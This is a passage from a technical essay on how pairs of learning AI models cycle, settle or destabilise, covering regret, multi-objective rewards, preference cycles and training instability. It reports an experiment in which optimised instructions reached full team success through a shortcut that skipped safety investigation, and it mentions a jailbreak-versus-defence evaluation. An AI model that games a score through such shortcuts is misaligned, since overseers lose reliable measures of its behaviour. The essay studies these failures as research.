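For other cycles, they give a polynomial-time test of stability. The test tracks a running score for each action, as in fictitious play. For each arrow in the cycle, a matrix converts the scores at the start of a stay at an outcome into the scores at its end. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a full loop. The cycle is stable if one eigenvalue of the product is larger in magnitude than all the others and its eigenvector describes a loop that visits the outcomes in the right order and spends a positive amount of time at each. For Shapley's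 cycle, the largest eigenvalue is the growth factor of about 273 found above.

The largest eigenvalue is 1 for the four-step cycle in matching pennies. Biggar and Papadimitriou call this cycle persistent but not stable, because learners keep visiting the outcomes in the same order but follow different loops depending on where they start. Their test checks a cycle we have already chosen. They don't know whether there is a fast way to find a stable cycle or to show that none exists.

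The graph leaves out the size of the payoffs, which sometimes matters. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game in which no player gains by leaving a certain group of outcomes, yet learners who start near the corresponding mixed policies can drift away. They also give a check that uses payoffs. For each pair of one outcome inside the group and one outside it, we add up what each player would gain by switching alone from its action in the inside outcome to its action in the outside one. If this total is never positive and no arrows leave the group, the group is an attractor of the replicator dynamic.

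Shapley's cycle passes this check. For a move from rock–paper towards both playing scissors, for instance, the first player would gain 1 by switching alone and the second would lose 1 by switching alone, for a total of 0. The totals for moving towards the other two draws are −2 and −1, and by symmetry the same holds for the rest of the cycle.

These results assume small steps, a fixed payoff table and learning close to the replicator dynamic. If two models choose among a few fixed strategies, a developer could estimate the payoff table from sampled games and draw the graph before training.

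### What low regret guarantees

Many learning rules that don't reach a Nash equilibrium still have low regret, meaning that no single action would have earned the player much more in hindsight. When both players have low regret, the record of their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one action while the other still follows the distribution.

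Abbadi and colleagues cite a guarantee that a player who starts from an equal mix of three actions and follows the replicator dynamic never has a total regret above ln 3, or about 1.1 payoff units, however long learning lasts. This also holds in Shapley's game, so two learners can cycle forever with almost no average regret.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be better than any Nash equilibrium. Suppose the six outcomes without draws are equally likely. Each player then earns 0.5 on average, but would earn 0 by committing to a fixed action. Each player's average policy is to play all three actions equally often, but two models following this policy independently would draw a third of their games and earn 0 on average. They can earn 0.5 each only if their actions are coordinated, as they are during the cycle.

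A developer who saves checkpoints during such a run may never save a model that plays the average policy, because each checkpoint is almost deterministic. Choosing a random checkpoint for each model separately breaks the coordination between them, so the developer would have to pair checkpoints from the same moment in training.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, low regret guarantees a bad result. Each time a model cooperates, it earns at least 1 point less than it would have by defecting, so a model with average regret below 0.01 must have cooperated in less than 1% of rounds. Repeating the game doesn't solve this problem, because regret is calculated as if the other player's moves were fixed. It doesn't account for the possibility that cooperating now would have led the other player to cooperate later.

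The guarantee also depends on the step size. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among learners with strongly aligned interests and fixed step sizes. Their regret can be large, and their average performance is worse than at equilibrium. In the zero-sum games that Sato and colleagues studied, chaotic learners following the replicator dynamic still earn their equilibrium payoffs on average.

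## How do complex goals make the mathematics harder?

So far each model has had one payoff for each joint outcome, and we have known all the payoffs. Developers often train on several goals at once, such as finishing a task, helping a partner and satisfying a judge. If the reward is a weighted sum of these goals, the earlier tools still apply because the sum is itself a single payoff, but the choice of weights can determine whether learning settles.

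### Two goals that together produce a cycle

Take the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let each model also value the other's payoff with weight w. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w. The first model's gain from cooperating is therefore

(4w − 1) − (1 + w)q

Below w = ¼ each model does better by defecting whatever the other does, and above w = ⅔ each does better by cooperating. Between these values, each model does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. The game then resembles chicken, and learning ends with one model cooperating and the other defecting.

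In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) obtain such a weight by having players trade shares of their rewards. If each player keeps a share s and hands over the rest, they have the same incentives as with w = (1 − s)/s. The temptation payoff in their dilemma is 4 instead of 5, so there is no chicken-like range, and both players switch from always preferring defection to always preferring cooperation at s = ¾, or w = ⅓. Our version has that range because the extra point of temptation makes defection more attractive against a cooperator than against a defector.

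Now fix w = 0.4 and add a second goal. The first model earns m when the two actions match, and the second model loses m. On its own, this goal is a form of matching pennies. The gains from cooperating become

first model: (0.6 − m) + (2m − 1.4)q

second model: (0.6 + m) − (2m + 1.4)p

At m = 1 these are −0.4 + 0.6q and 1.6 − 3.4p. The interaction terms, 0.6 and −3.4, have opposite signs, so the eigenvalues are ±√(−2.04), or about ±1.43i. The rest point, at p ≈ 0.47 and q ≈ 0.67, lies inside the square, and the pair cycles around it. At m = 0 the pair ran to a corner unless it started exactly on the saddle's attracting line.

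| Size of m | Pure Nash equilibria | Where naive learners go |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Either model cooperates alone | One of the two, depending on the start |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | The second model cooperates alone | That equilibrium |
| Above 0.8 | None | A cycle |

In the earlier model's terms, the shared part s stays at −1.4 while the opposed part k equals 2m. The opposed part exceeds the shared part in magnitude once m passes 0.7, but cycling starts only at m = 0.8, because until then the rest point lies outside the square.

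The second model does better when learning cycles than when it settles at a slightly lower m. In points from the original dilemma alone, the first model gets 5 and the second gets 0 when m is between 0.6 and 0.8. At m = 1, they average 2.88 and 1.90 over a full cycle with small steps.

The two goals also interact. Cycling requires m above 2 if neither model gives weight to the other's payoff, and above 3 if each weights the other's payoff as much as its own. The threshold is lowest, at about 0.71, when w is about 0.43, so this pair cycles most easily when each model gives moderate weight to the other's payoff.

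In some systems the weights on the objectives change during training. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent learns which objectives to prioritise while the whole team trains on a system-level objective. In a simulated environment of moving particles, this produced better trade-offs than the baselines, and the variant with changing priorities did best. Those agents shared an overall objective, but if our two models adjusted m in a similar way, they could settle early in training and then start to cycle once m passed 0.8.

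### Utilities that aren't weighted sums

A developer who wants a fair division might reward the logarithm of each payoff, so that a point matters more to whoever has less. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give each player the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of the other's. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if α is at least

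log(T/R) / log(R/S)

where T, R and S are again the temptation, reward and sucker payoffs. The formula needs S to be above 0, so we have to add a constant to our payoffs first. Adding 1 gives a threshold of about 0.29. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until α reaches 0.63, so between these values the game is a stag hunt. If we add 10 instead, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium at 0.31 and mutual cooperation becomes one only at 0.55, which makes the game chicken in between. With a weighted sum, adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing. With logarithms, it can change which game the models are playing.

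As long as the utility applies to each outcome separately, we still get an ordinary payoff table, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. This can fail when the utility applies to average payoffs, as it does for a user who cares about balance over many games and not within each one. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, prove this with a game in which both players receive the same two scores, one for each objective:

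| | Second player: left | Second player: middle | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: left** | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **First player: middle** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **First player: right** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

The first player's utility is the sum of the squares of the two average scores, and the second player's is their product. The averages always add up to 4, so we can write them as 2 + d and 2 − d. The utilities are then 8 + 2d² and 4 − d², so the first player wants the averages as far apart as possible and the second wants them equal. Whatever the first player does, the second can bring d to 0. But when d is 0, the first player can always gain by playing only left or only right, so no pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

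Nash's theorem assumes that players lose nothing by mixing two equally good actions. Here, if the second player always plays middle, left and right are each worth 10 to the first player, but an equal mix of them is worth only 8. If the utility were applied to each outcome instead, the mix would also be worth 10, and the pair would be at an equilibrium with utilities of 10 and 3.

Rădulescu and colleagues trained two learners on this game 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. The learners estimated each action's average scores and calculated their best policy from those estimates. Their behaviour did not settle even as random exploration faded.

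Gradient learners may appear to settle when the scores balance (d = 0), because both utilities have zero slope there and neither model updates, although the first model is then at its worst policy. A small imbalance grows at first, because the first model's gradient is twice as steep as the second's. Once the first model reaches an extreme, the second restores the balance and both models' updates shrink. A little noise in the first model's policy can then send the pair to the opposite extreme.

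There are several ways to get an equilibrium back:

- We can restrict the utilities. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, prove that an equilibrium exists if every utility is continuous and quasiconcave, which means that a blend of two average payoffs is never worse than the worse of the two. The second player's utility passes this test, but the first player's does not.
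- We can let players randomise over whole policies. Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists for continuous utilities. In the game above, the first player would flip a coin once and then play only left or only right for the whole period over which the user averages. A developer could do the same by keeping two checkpoints and choosing one at random for each period.
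- We can add a shared signal. Rădulescu and colleagues recommended left to the first player 75% of the time and right 25%, and always recommended middle to the second. Learners that judged each recommendation separately kept following it, while learners that averaged over all the recommendations drifted away.

When nobody knows how a user will weigh the goals, one option is to look for Pareto-Nash equilibria, where no player can improve one objective by changing alone without worsening another. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that these always exist and are exactly the Nash equilibria of all the games we get by choosing positive weights. Learners settle in some of these games and cycle in others, so the concept does not predict the dynamics. The paper also gives a method that explores before anyone chooses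 the weights, then computes an equilibrium for whichever weights a user picks. The method requires an exact equilibrium solver, and the bound on the exploration needed grows with the square of the number of states, which would make it impractical if every possible conversation counted as a state.

Attitudes to risk are another source of nonlinearity. With ordinary expected payoffs, the gain from an action is linear in the other player's probability, so it changes sign at most once. If a model judges an action by its average payoff minus a penalty for variance, for example, the gain can change sign twice and create an extra rest point. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) avoids the missing-equilibrium problem by having players evaluate each pure action separately. It proves that fictitious play still converges in two-action games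 if the number of sign changes is finite. It also constructs a game in which learning fails to converge, where one player has two actions and judges each by the average of its worst outcomes, while the other has three actions and maximises its expected payoff. Ordinary fictitious play converges in games of that size unless there are ties.

### Preferences that go in circles

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. This assumes that a single number can represent how good each answer is. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B and C as follows:

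| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person** | A | B | C |
| **Second person** | B | C | A |
| **Third person** | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, since A's score would have to be higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

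A developer may not notice the problem, because fitting a reward model still produces scores. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the standard model gives all three answers the same score, so training doesn't favor any of them. If nobody compared C with A, the model would rank A first and C last only because that comparison was missing.

We can replace the scores with a game in which two policies each produce an answer, and the first policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this approach, called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains towards the equilibrium of that game. For the three people above, the game is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of ⅓, and the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. No other policy can beat it on average,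 even though every answer loses to another.

This makes the goal well defined but brings back cycling. If a naive learner plays this game against itself and updates its probabilities directly, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are about ±0.58i, so the model would drift from A to C to B and back to A. Each new checkpoint could beat a recent one without any lasting improvement. Special algorithms for preference games are designed to prevent this.

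When two models compete for the approval of a panel, disagreement among the judges can also add a rotating part to the models' payoffs, even if the task has a best answer for each judge.

### Private information

A model may know something that the other doesn't, such as its own budget or the contents of a document. Its policy is then a set of probabilities instead of a single one, because it can act differently for each thing it might know. In the usual approach, which Hao and colleagues outline, each player has a private type and maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about the other's type.

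Suppose each model in our dilemma privately has w = 0 or w = 1 with equal probability. Models with w = 0 always defect and models with w = 1 always cooperate. Someone who sees only their actions would see cooperation half the time and might mistake this for a mixed equilibrium, although neither model randomises.

We can still use an ordinary payoff table if we list every rule that assigns an action to each type. With two actions and two types, there are four rules. With ten types there are 1,024, so the table for two models has over a million cells. Describing a policy also takes more than one number, so the results that rule out chaos in two-action games no longer apply.

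*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a game in which each of two agents has a case with one hidden unsafe option that only the other agent can find. An agent can answer a local question for a reward of 0.35, or forgo that reward and lose k to reveal the other agent's unsafe option and post a warning. It then earns 0.15 if its own final choice is correct and another 0.5 if both agents' choices are correct.

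If both agents investigate, each gets 0.65 − k, compared with 0.35 if neither does, so both prefer joint investigation when k is below 0.30. But an agent whose partner investigates can get 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 by staying with its local question, which is more than 0.65 − k when k is above 0.15. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when k is between 0.15 and 0.30.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Malenfant did not train on the game, investigated in 98.9% of cases at k = 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Its behaviour changed near the point where investigating stops benefiting the pair, well after the point where it stops benefiting the individual. An equilibrium analysis would have predicted a switch at the earlier point. These results describe only the model's behaviour before reward training on the game, which could still push it towards the individual incentive.

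### A judge that changes or can be gamed

All the results so far assume a fixed payoff table. If a learned judge provides the rewards and the developer updates the judge during training, the table changes. It also changes when a question-setter's target depends on how well the solver is doing.

The worked example shows that a temporary change can have lasting effects. Suppose a judge awards the matching bonus, with m = 0.5, and the models have settled into a state where only the first cooperates. The first model gets 0 points from the dilemma and the second gets 5. An update to the judge then raises m to 0.7. The first model now does better by defecting, whatever the second does, so it switches, and the second model then learns to cooperate. When another update returns m to 0.5, the models keep their swapped roles, because this state is also an equilibrium at that value.

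If the judge changes much more slowly than the models learn, we can analyse each version of the judge as a separate fixed game and watch for thresholds such as 0.6 and 0.8. If it changes about as fast, we must treat it as a third learner and give its parameters their own rows and columns in the Jacobian. Two models that would settle under any fixed judge may then cycle together with the judge.

A fixed judge can cause a different problem if models find a way to score well that the developer didn't consider. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions to raise the game's overall score, without changing their weights. For Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases it investigated fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value in the games used for optimisation. The new instructions relied on this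 pattern, so the agents could succeed without investigating. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to 0% when he reversed it.

An analysis with two actions, investigating and not investigating, would have missed this because the winning policy used information the analysis left out. A developer can look for such shortcuts by changing hidden regularities and measuring each step separately from the final score. Malenfant also proposes a training method that replays matched games with and without an investigation and credits the investigation with the difference it makes. Models trained this way kept investigating under all three patterns.

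### Goals stated in language

Developers increasingly give agents instructions such as "collaborate efficiently" instead of a formula. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that translating an intention into a numerical reward always loses something. It proposes having language models generate the rewards from descriptions. But if nobody has written down the payoffs, we can't calculate u, u′ or the eigenvalues.

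One option is to connect the words to a small number of parameters. Our w is close to what psychologists call social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's welfare relative to their own. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives language models such an orientation in a game where two players take turns deciding whether to continue cooperating. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) starts from formulas instead, fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices a self-interested or a moral utility function implies in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn.

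We could also estimate the weight w from behaviour by varying the payoffs. If cooperating lowers a model's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the model should cooperate when c/b is below w, so the ratio at which it switches between cooperating and defecting gives an estimate of w. A single payoff table can leave a wide range of possible weights. For example, a model that always defects at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 could have any w below ¼.

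This works only if a stable weight explains the model's choices. In another of Malenfant's experiments, Anthropic's Fable 5 investigated in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its assigned payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss but put preventing the other agent's unsafe choice first. A payoff table based on the instructions would have predicted that it would not investigate in these cases.

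### Estimating the payoffs from play

When we don't know the payoffs, we can estimate them by having the models play. We choose some strategies for each side, such as saved checkpoints or different prompts, play every combination many times, and enter the average rewards in a table. We can then analyze these estimates with any tool for payoff tables.

Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose a table of results for matches between prompts that try to break a model's safety rules and the defences against them. Each match produces four numbers, one for each of the two objectives on each side. An attacker wants to succeed without being easy to detect, and a defender wants to block attacks without refusing harmless requests. Keeping the objectives separate lets us recalculate the table later for any weights. Applying a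 utility to each outcome would also require the individual results, not just their averages.

The main difficulty is the number of games needed. Suppose the reward in each cell has a standard deviation of 2, about the same as in our dilemma when all four outcomes are equally likely. To detect a difference of 0.5 between two cells, with a standard error half that size, we need 128 games per cell. For a difference of 0.05, we need 12,800. Ten strategies on each side make 100 cells, so the totals are 12,800 games and 1.28 million games. Raj and Deb suggest sampling opponents or training a model that uses less compute to predict the results, but its prediction errors then affect the table.

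Small errors matter most near a threshold. At m = 0.75 in the worked example, the first model loses 0.05 by cooperating with a cooperator. If we overestimate its payoff from doing so by 0.1, the preference graph contains a four-step cycle, although the real pair would settle. Bichler and colleagues' measure uses the whole table, so one wrong cell affects it less, but it wouldn't reliably separate the two cases either. Its true value is 0.49 at m = 0.75 and 0.47 at m = 0.8, where cycling begins.

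Even with more games, the table covers only the strategies we chose. Training may produce others, like the shortcut in Malenfant's game, and it also moves through policies that the table leaves out. Mixing two rows equally means choosing one of two checkpoints at random before each game. A network whose weights lie halfway between those of a cooperator and a defector may behave quite differently from that mixture. The gradient depends on what happens when the weights change slightly. We can therefore use an estimated table to compare how saved policies would do against each other, but not to determine whether training can get from one to another.

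## What changes when each policy is a large neural network?

A payoff table lists the rewards for each combination of behaviours, but training changes behaviour through the network's weights. The network determines which behaviours change together when a weight changes, and how fast. Two pairs of models with identical payoffs can therefore learn differently.

### From behaviour to weights

Suppose a few numbers describe a model's behaviour, such as its probability of cooperating in each of several situations. Let g be the gradient of its payoff with respect to those numbers, and let J be the matrix of how much each number changes when each weight changes a little. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is Jᵀg, and a small step along it changes the behaviour in proportion to

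JJᵀg

The earlier sections mostly treated JJᵀ as the identity matrix. In a real network, its diagonal entries determine how fast each behaviour changes, and its off-diagonal entries determine how much an update for one situation changes behaviour in another.

If each model has only one probability, JJᵀ is a single non-negative number, such as the factor p²(1 − p)² in the one-weight policy gradient. It changes the speed of learning but not the sign of any gain. With several behaviours, spillover can also change the direction of learning, and a game that would otherwise converge can fail to.

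For example, let two models meet in two situations. The first controls x₁ and x₂, the second controls y₁ and y₂, and their payoffs are

V₁ = −½a(x₁² + x₂²) + x₁y₁ − 4x₂y₂

V₂ = −½a(y₁² + y₂²) − 4x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

The second situation is the first with the roles swapped. If each model can adjust its two numbers independently, the eigenvalues in each situation are −a ± 2i. With damping a = 0.1 and small steps, the pair therefore spirals into the rest point at zero.

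Now let the first model's numbers depend on two weights, with x₁ = w₁ and x₂ = ½w₁ + 0.87w₂, and let the second model work the same way. JJᵀ then has 1s on the diagonal and ½s elsewhere, so half of any update for one situation carries over to the other. Two of the four eigenvalues become 0.65 ± 1.61i, so the two models spiral away from the rest point. The payoffs and the rest point are unchanged, but y₂ now affects x₁ through the spillover with strength 2, while x₁'s own partner, y₁, affects it only with strength 1.

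If a share c of each update carries over, the pair diverges whenever the damping a is below 1.5c, where 1.5 is the size of the shared interaction s in each situation. Once the damping exceeds 1.5, no spillover below 100% can destabilise this rest point when steps are small. The game is then strongly monotone, which means that when the models move from one point to another, the joint update field changes in a way that opposes the move, by at least a fixed proportion of the move's length. The opposed part k doesn't affect this condition, so a game can be strongly monotone even when rotation is strong.

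### Hidden games

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) introduced hidden games as a way to study this gap. In a hidden game, each player controls parameters, a smooth function turns them into a policy, and the payoffs depend only on the policies. The paper was motivated by generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it.

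Flokas and colleagues first analysed zero-sum games with two actions. The other player's policy affects only how fast a player's weights change and whether the update raises or lowers the probability of a given action. Each player's weights therefore move back and forth along a single curve, the path of steepest ascent through their starting point. Flokas and colleagues call a start safe if both players' curves pass through their equilibrium probabilities and neither player starts where its gradient is zero. From a safe start away from the equilibrium, the players cycle forever in continuous time, and their average policies converge to the equilibrium.

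From an unsafe start, the pair can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium of the hidden game. Suppose the first player in matching pennies has a network whose probability of heads has a local maximum at 0.4, and training starts nearby with the second player mostly showing heads. The second player wins on a mismatch and the first mostly shows tails, so the second moves towards always showing heads. The first player then raises its probability of heads but gets stuck at 0.4. Its payoff is −0.2, although always showing heads would earn it 1. Both policies have stopped changing, so the run looks as if it has converged.

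Flokas and colleagues prove that in hidden zero-sum games with sigmoid functions, the quantity conserved in continuous time never decreases when steps are finite. The pair therefore still can't converge to the equilibrium from any safe starting point other than the equilibrium itself.

### When guarantees carry over

*Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a convergence guarantee for behaviours also holds for weights. Each player must be able to change its behaviour in every direction by adjusting its weights, so J must have full rank, with singular values that stay between two positive bounds. The hidden game must be monotone. The players also multiply their gradients by a matrix built from J to cancel JJᵀ. In our two-situation example, this correction removes the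 spillover and restores the eigenvalues −0.1 ± 2i.

With exact gradients and small enough steps, the corrected method converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of a hidden strongly monotone game. If the game is only monotone, like an undamped zero-sum game, the guarantee applies to an average of past behaviour, and there is no efficient way to find weights that produce this average in a general network.

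The corrected method was tested on a game in which 30 players each choose a probability of visiting a bar that may become crowded. Small networks with five adjustable inputs per player produced these probabilities. Across 100 random starts, the corrected method converged to the equilibrium, while ordinary gradient descent did not.

These conditions are hard for a language model to meet. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token answers, which is more than the model has weights, so it can't adjust all their probabilities independently. Full rank is more plausible if only a few behaviours affect the payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player with one-token moves and one round of memory needs only five probabilities. But strongly monotone games have only one equilibrium, which rules out the repeated dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken.

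Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that ordinary gradient updates converge without the correction in zero-sum games with added damping, where two-layer networks take turns updating. If the networks are wide enough, random initial weights make J well behaved with high probability. The proof then bounds the total distance the weights travel to show that they stay in the region where J is well behaved.

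The theorem requires the network's width (its number of hidden units) to grow at least as fast as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs in each. Similar results for a single learner require a width that grows as n. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, n³/d is ten million, before constants and logarithmic factors. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave deep networks and games that aren't zero-sum to future work, so the theorem doesn't cover two language models that can cooperate or defect.

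### When both sides share weights

Self-play restricts the pair further because one model plays both sides. In chicken, it settles at a mixed point where each side swerves half the time and earns 2 on average. Two separate models would move away from that point.

Both sides would earn more if the policy they share always swerved. When both swerve with probability p, each earns 5p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1, where each earns 3. Self-play stops at p = ½ because the update treats each role's opponent as fixed, even though the same weights control both. If the developer rewarded each role with the sum of the two payoffs, the gain from swerving would be 5 − 4p, which is always positive, so training would reach p = 1.

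Self-play has a stronger guarantee when all players receive the same payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that if no small change to the shared policy improves the payoff, no single player can gain by changing policy alone, however large the change. This guarantee requires common payoffs. In the game of Chicken, always swerving is the best shared policy, but either driver would gain by going straight.

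Even with a common payoff, the shared policy may be unstable once the players can differ. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two taxis must serve two groups of passengers, and the team earns 2 if they go to different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. The best shared policy is to choose at random, which earns 1.5 on average. But if one taxi starts to favour one group, the second does better by always serving the other group, and separate learners would divide the work and earn 2. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside degenerate cases, a locally optimal shared policy is stable against such joint changes only if it is deterministic. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared policy they found was randomised in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

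A prompt that names the role lets the two sides diverge, but perhaps only slowly. Suppose the role label influences the output a tenth as much as the weights shared by both roles. Near the mixed point in chicken, a small difference between the roles then grows a hundredth as fast as it would in separate one-weight models, doubling in about 550 units of training time instead of about 5.5. A developer who stopped the run before then could mistake an unstable policy for a settled one.

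Convergence in a self-play experiment therefore doesn't show that two separately trained models would also converge. Freezing one copy and training the other isn't a sufficient check. At the mixed point in chicken, swerving and going straight both earn 2 against the frozen copy, so the trained copy has no incentive to move. A better check is to duplicate the weights, make a small change to one copy, and train both. In chicken, we expect the copies to separate, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' pairs of models did.

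### Strategic and numerical instability

The cycles described so far come from incentives. Each model responds correctly to the other, but the responses don't settle. Training can also fail, even with a single learner, because it estimates or scales the updates badly.

In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed the training of policies for a simulated running robot. One brief jump in the learning rate permanently ruined a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Policies trained with two other algorithms remained stable, although all three had earned similar rewards before the jump.

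Two simple tests can help distinguish a strategic cycle from a numerical failure when two models train together. The first is to freeze one model. A strategic cycle should then stop, because the remaining learner has a fixed problem to solve, while a numerical failure may continue. The second is to reduce the step size. A strategic cycle should continue more slowly, as in matching pennies, while a failure caused by oversized updates should shrink or disappear.

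### One baseline for several agents

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of numerical instability among language models that fully cooperate. In its experiments, every agent on a team received the same reward for a run, based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The usual method normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. But some agents act more often in runs that fail, so the rewards attached to their outputs have a different mean, μₖ, and standard deviation, σₖ.

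The second moment of an agent's gradient is the average of its squared length. Apart from a correction that the team found was usually small, the common baseline multiplies it by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

This follows from splitting each reward's distance from μ into its distance from μₖ and the distance between the two means.

Suppose seven of eight runs succeed and earn 1, while the other fails and earns 0. Then μ = 0.875 and σ² ≈ 0.109. A search agent acts three times in the failed run and once in a successful one, so μₖ = 0.25 and σₖ² = 0.1875. The factor is

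(0.1875 + 0.3906) / 0.1094 ≈ 5.3

and the typical length of the agent's gradient is about 2.3 times what it would be with a matching baseline. The update is also lopsided. Each output in the failed run gets a score of −2.65 and the one in the successful run gets +0.38, so training discourages most of what the agent did. Feng and colleagues' remedy is to use μₖ and σₖ for each agent. The scores become −0.58 and +1.73, which average to zero over the agent's four outputs, and the factor becomes 1.

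In experiments with three separate models that searched for information and answered questions, the shared baseline produced frequent spikes in the gradient norm (the length of the gradient). In one failed run with 7-billion-parameter models, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became NaN, an invalid number. The system stopped calling the search agent, and average accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 43.8% with per-agent baselines. Using only the per-agent mean gave 39.1%, and using only the per-agent standard deviation gave 42.9%.

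The formula alone can't explain a norm of 80. In a group of N runs, no reward can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean, so the factor is at most N − 1. The search experiments used groups of five, so the factor was at most 4 and could at most double the typical norm. The rest must come from the network's sensitivity to its weights, which probably grew over successive bad updates.

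Across four configurations in each domain, per-agent baselines raised average accuracy from 57.6% to 60.8% in mathematics and from 34.7% to 40.0% in search. The gains of 5.6% and 15.2% that the paper reports are relative, and equal about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. About three quarters of the search gain comes from the configuration that failed. The other three improved by about 1.8 points on average.

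All the agents had the same goal, so this instability arose without a conflict of interest. A developer who sees two competing models become unstable should therefore check the baselines before blaming the incentives.

### What appears in a training log

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems that arise even when only one model trains, including noisy rewards, outdated samples and entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across possible outputs, and it collapses when the model almost always produces the same output.

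Entropy collapse can look like convergence because the rewards and updates both become steady. If a model defects 1% of the time, a group of eight independent samples contains no defection 92% of the time. When the partner always cooperates, all the rewards in such a group are equal, so the group contributes no reward gradient. A developer can check whether the pair has really converged by forcing the model to take the missing action and measuring its payoff. If that action has a higher payoff than the model's usual one, the pair hasn't reached an equilibrium.

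Clipping limits how much one batch of samples can change an output's probability. With a limit of 20%, an output with a probability of 1% stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.2%. Raising that probability to 50% would then take roughly 22 batches, even if every batch favoured the output. Clipping can therefore slow the return of cooperation once it has become rare. It also biases the gradient, although Mazumdar and colleagues note that a slight bias doesn't greatly change learning near a typical equilibrium.

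| Cause | Typical signs in the log | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic cycling | The two models' action frequencies rise and fall in turn, with ordinary gradient norms | Freeze one model |
| Badly scaled gradients | One agent's gradient norm spikes, sometimes followed by falling reward or NaN | Compare reward means and spreads by agent |
| Sampling noise | Rewards and gradients jump irregularly between batches | Use larger batches |
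| Clipping | Many outputs hit the limit while rare actions become common only slowly | Loosen the limit in a short test run |
| Loss of diversity | Entropy nears zero and most groups have identical rewards | Force the missing action |

These signs can overlap. Sampling noise can sustain regular cycles, as it did for Galla's learners, and a strategic change can cause a numerical failure. For example, if a verifier learns to call the search agent only for difficult cases, the search agent's rewards move away from the group's mean and its gradients grow. The same checks are useful for methods designed to encourage cooperation, such as Advantage Alignment, under which some runs also diverged.

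## Which changes to the learning rule help?

A change to the learning rule can stop two models from rotating around a rest point, or it can bring them to a better rest point. These aims are separate. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, learning doesn't rotate, so a method that only damps rotation still leaves both models defecting.

### Looking ahead before each step

In matching pennies, plain updates spiral outward because each model responds to the other's current policy, which is about to change. The extragradient method corrects for this by having both models take a provisional step and measure their gradients there. They then return to where they started and take the real step with those gradients.

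Let x = p − ½ and y = q − ½, so that the joint update field is (4y, −4x). The provisional step leads to (x + 4ηy, y − 4ηx), and the real update is

new x = x + 4η(y − 4ηx) = (1 − 16η²)x + 4ηy

new y = y − 4η(x + 4ηy) = (1 − 16η²)y − 4ηx

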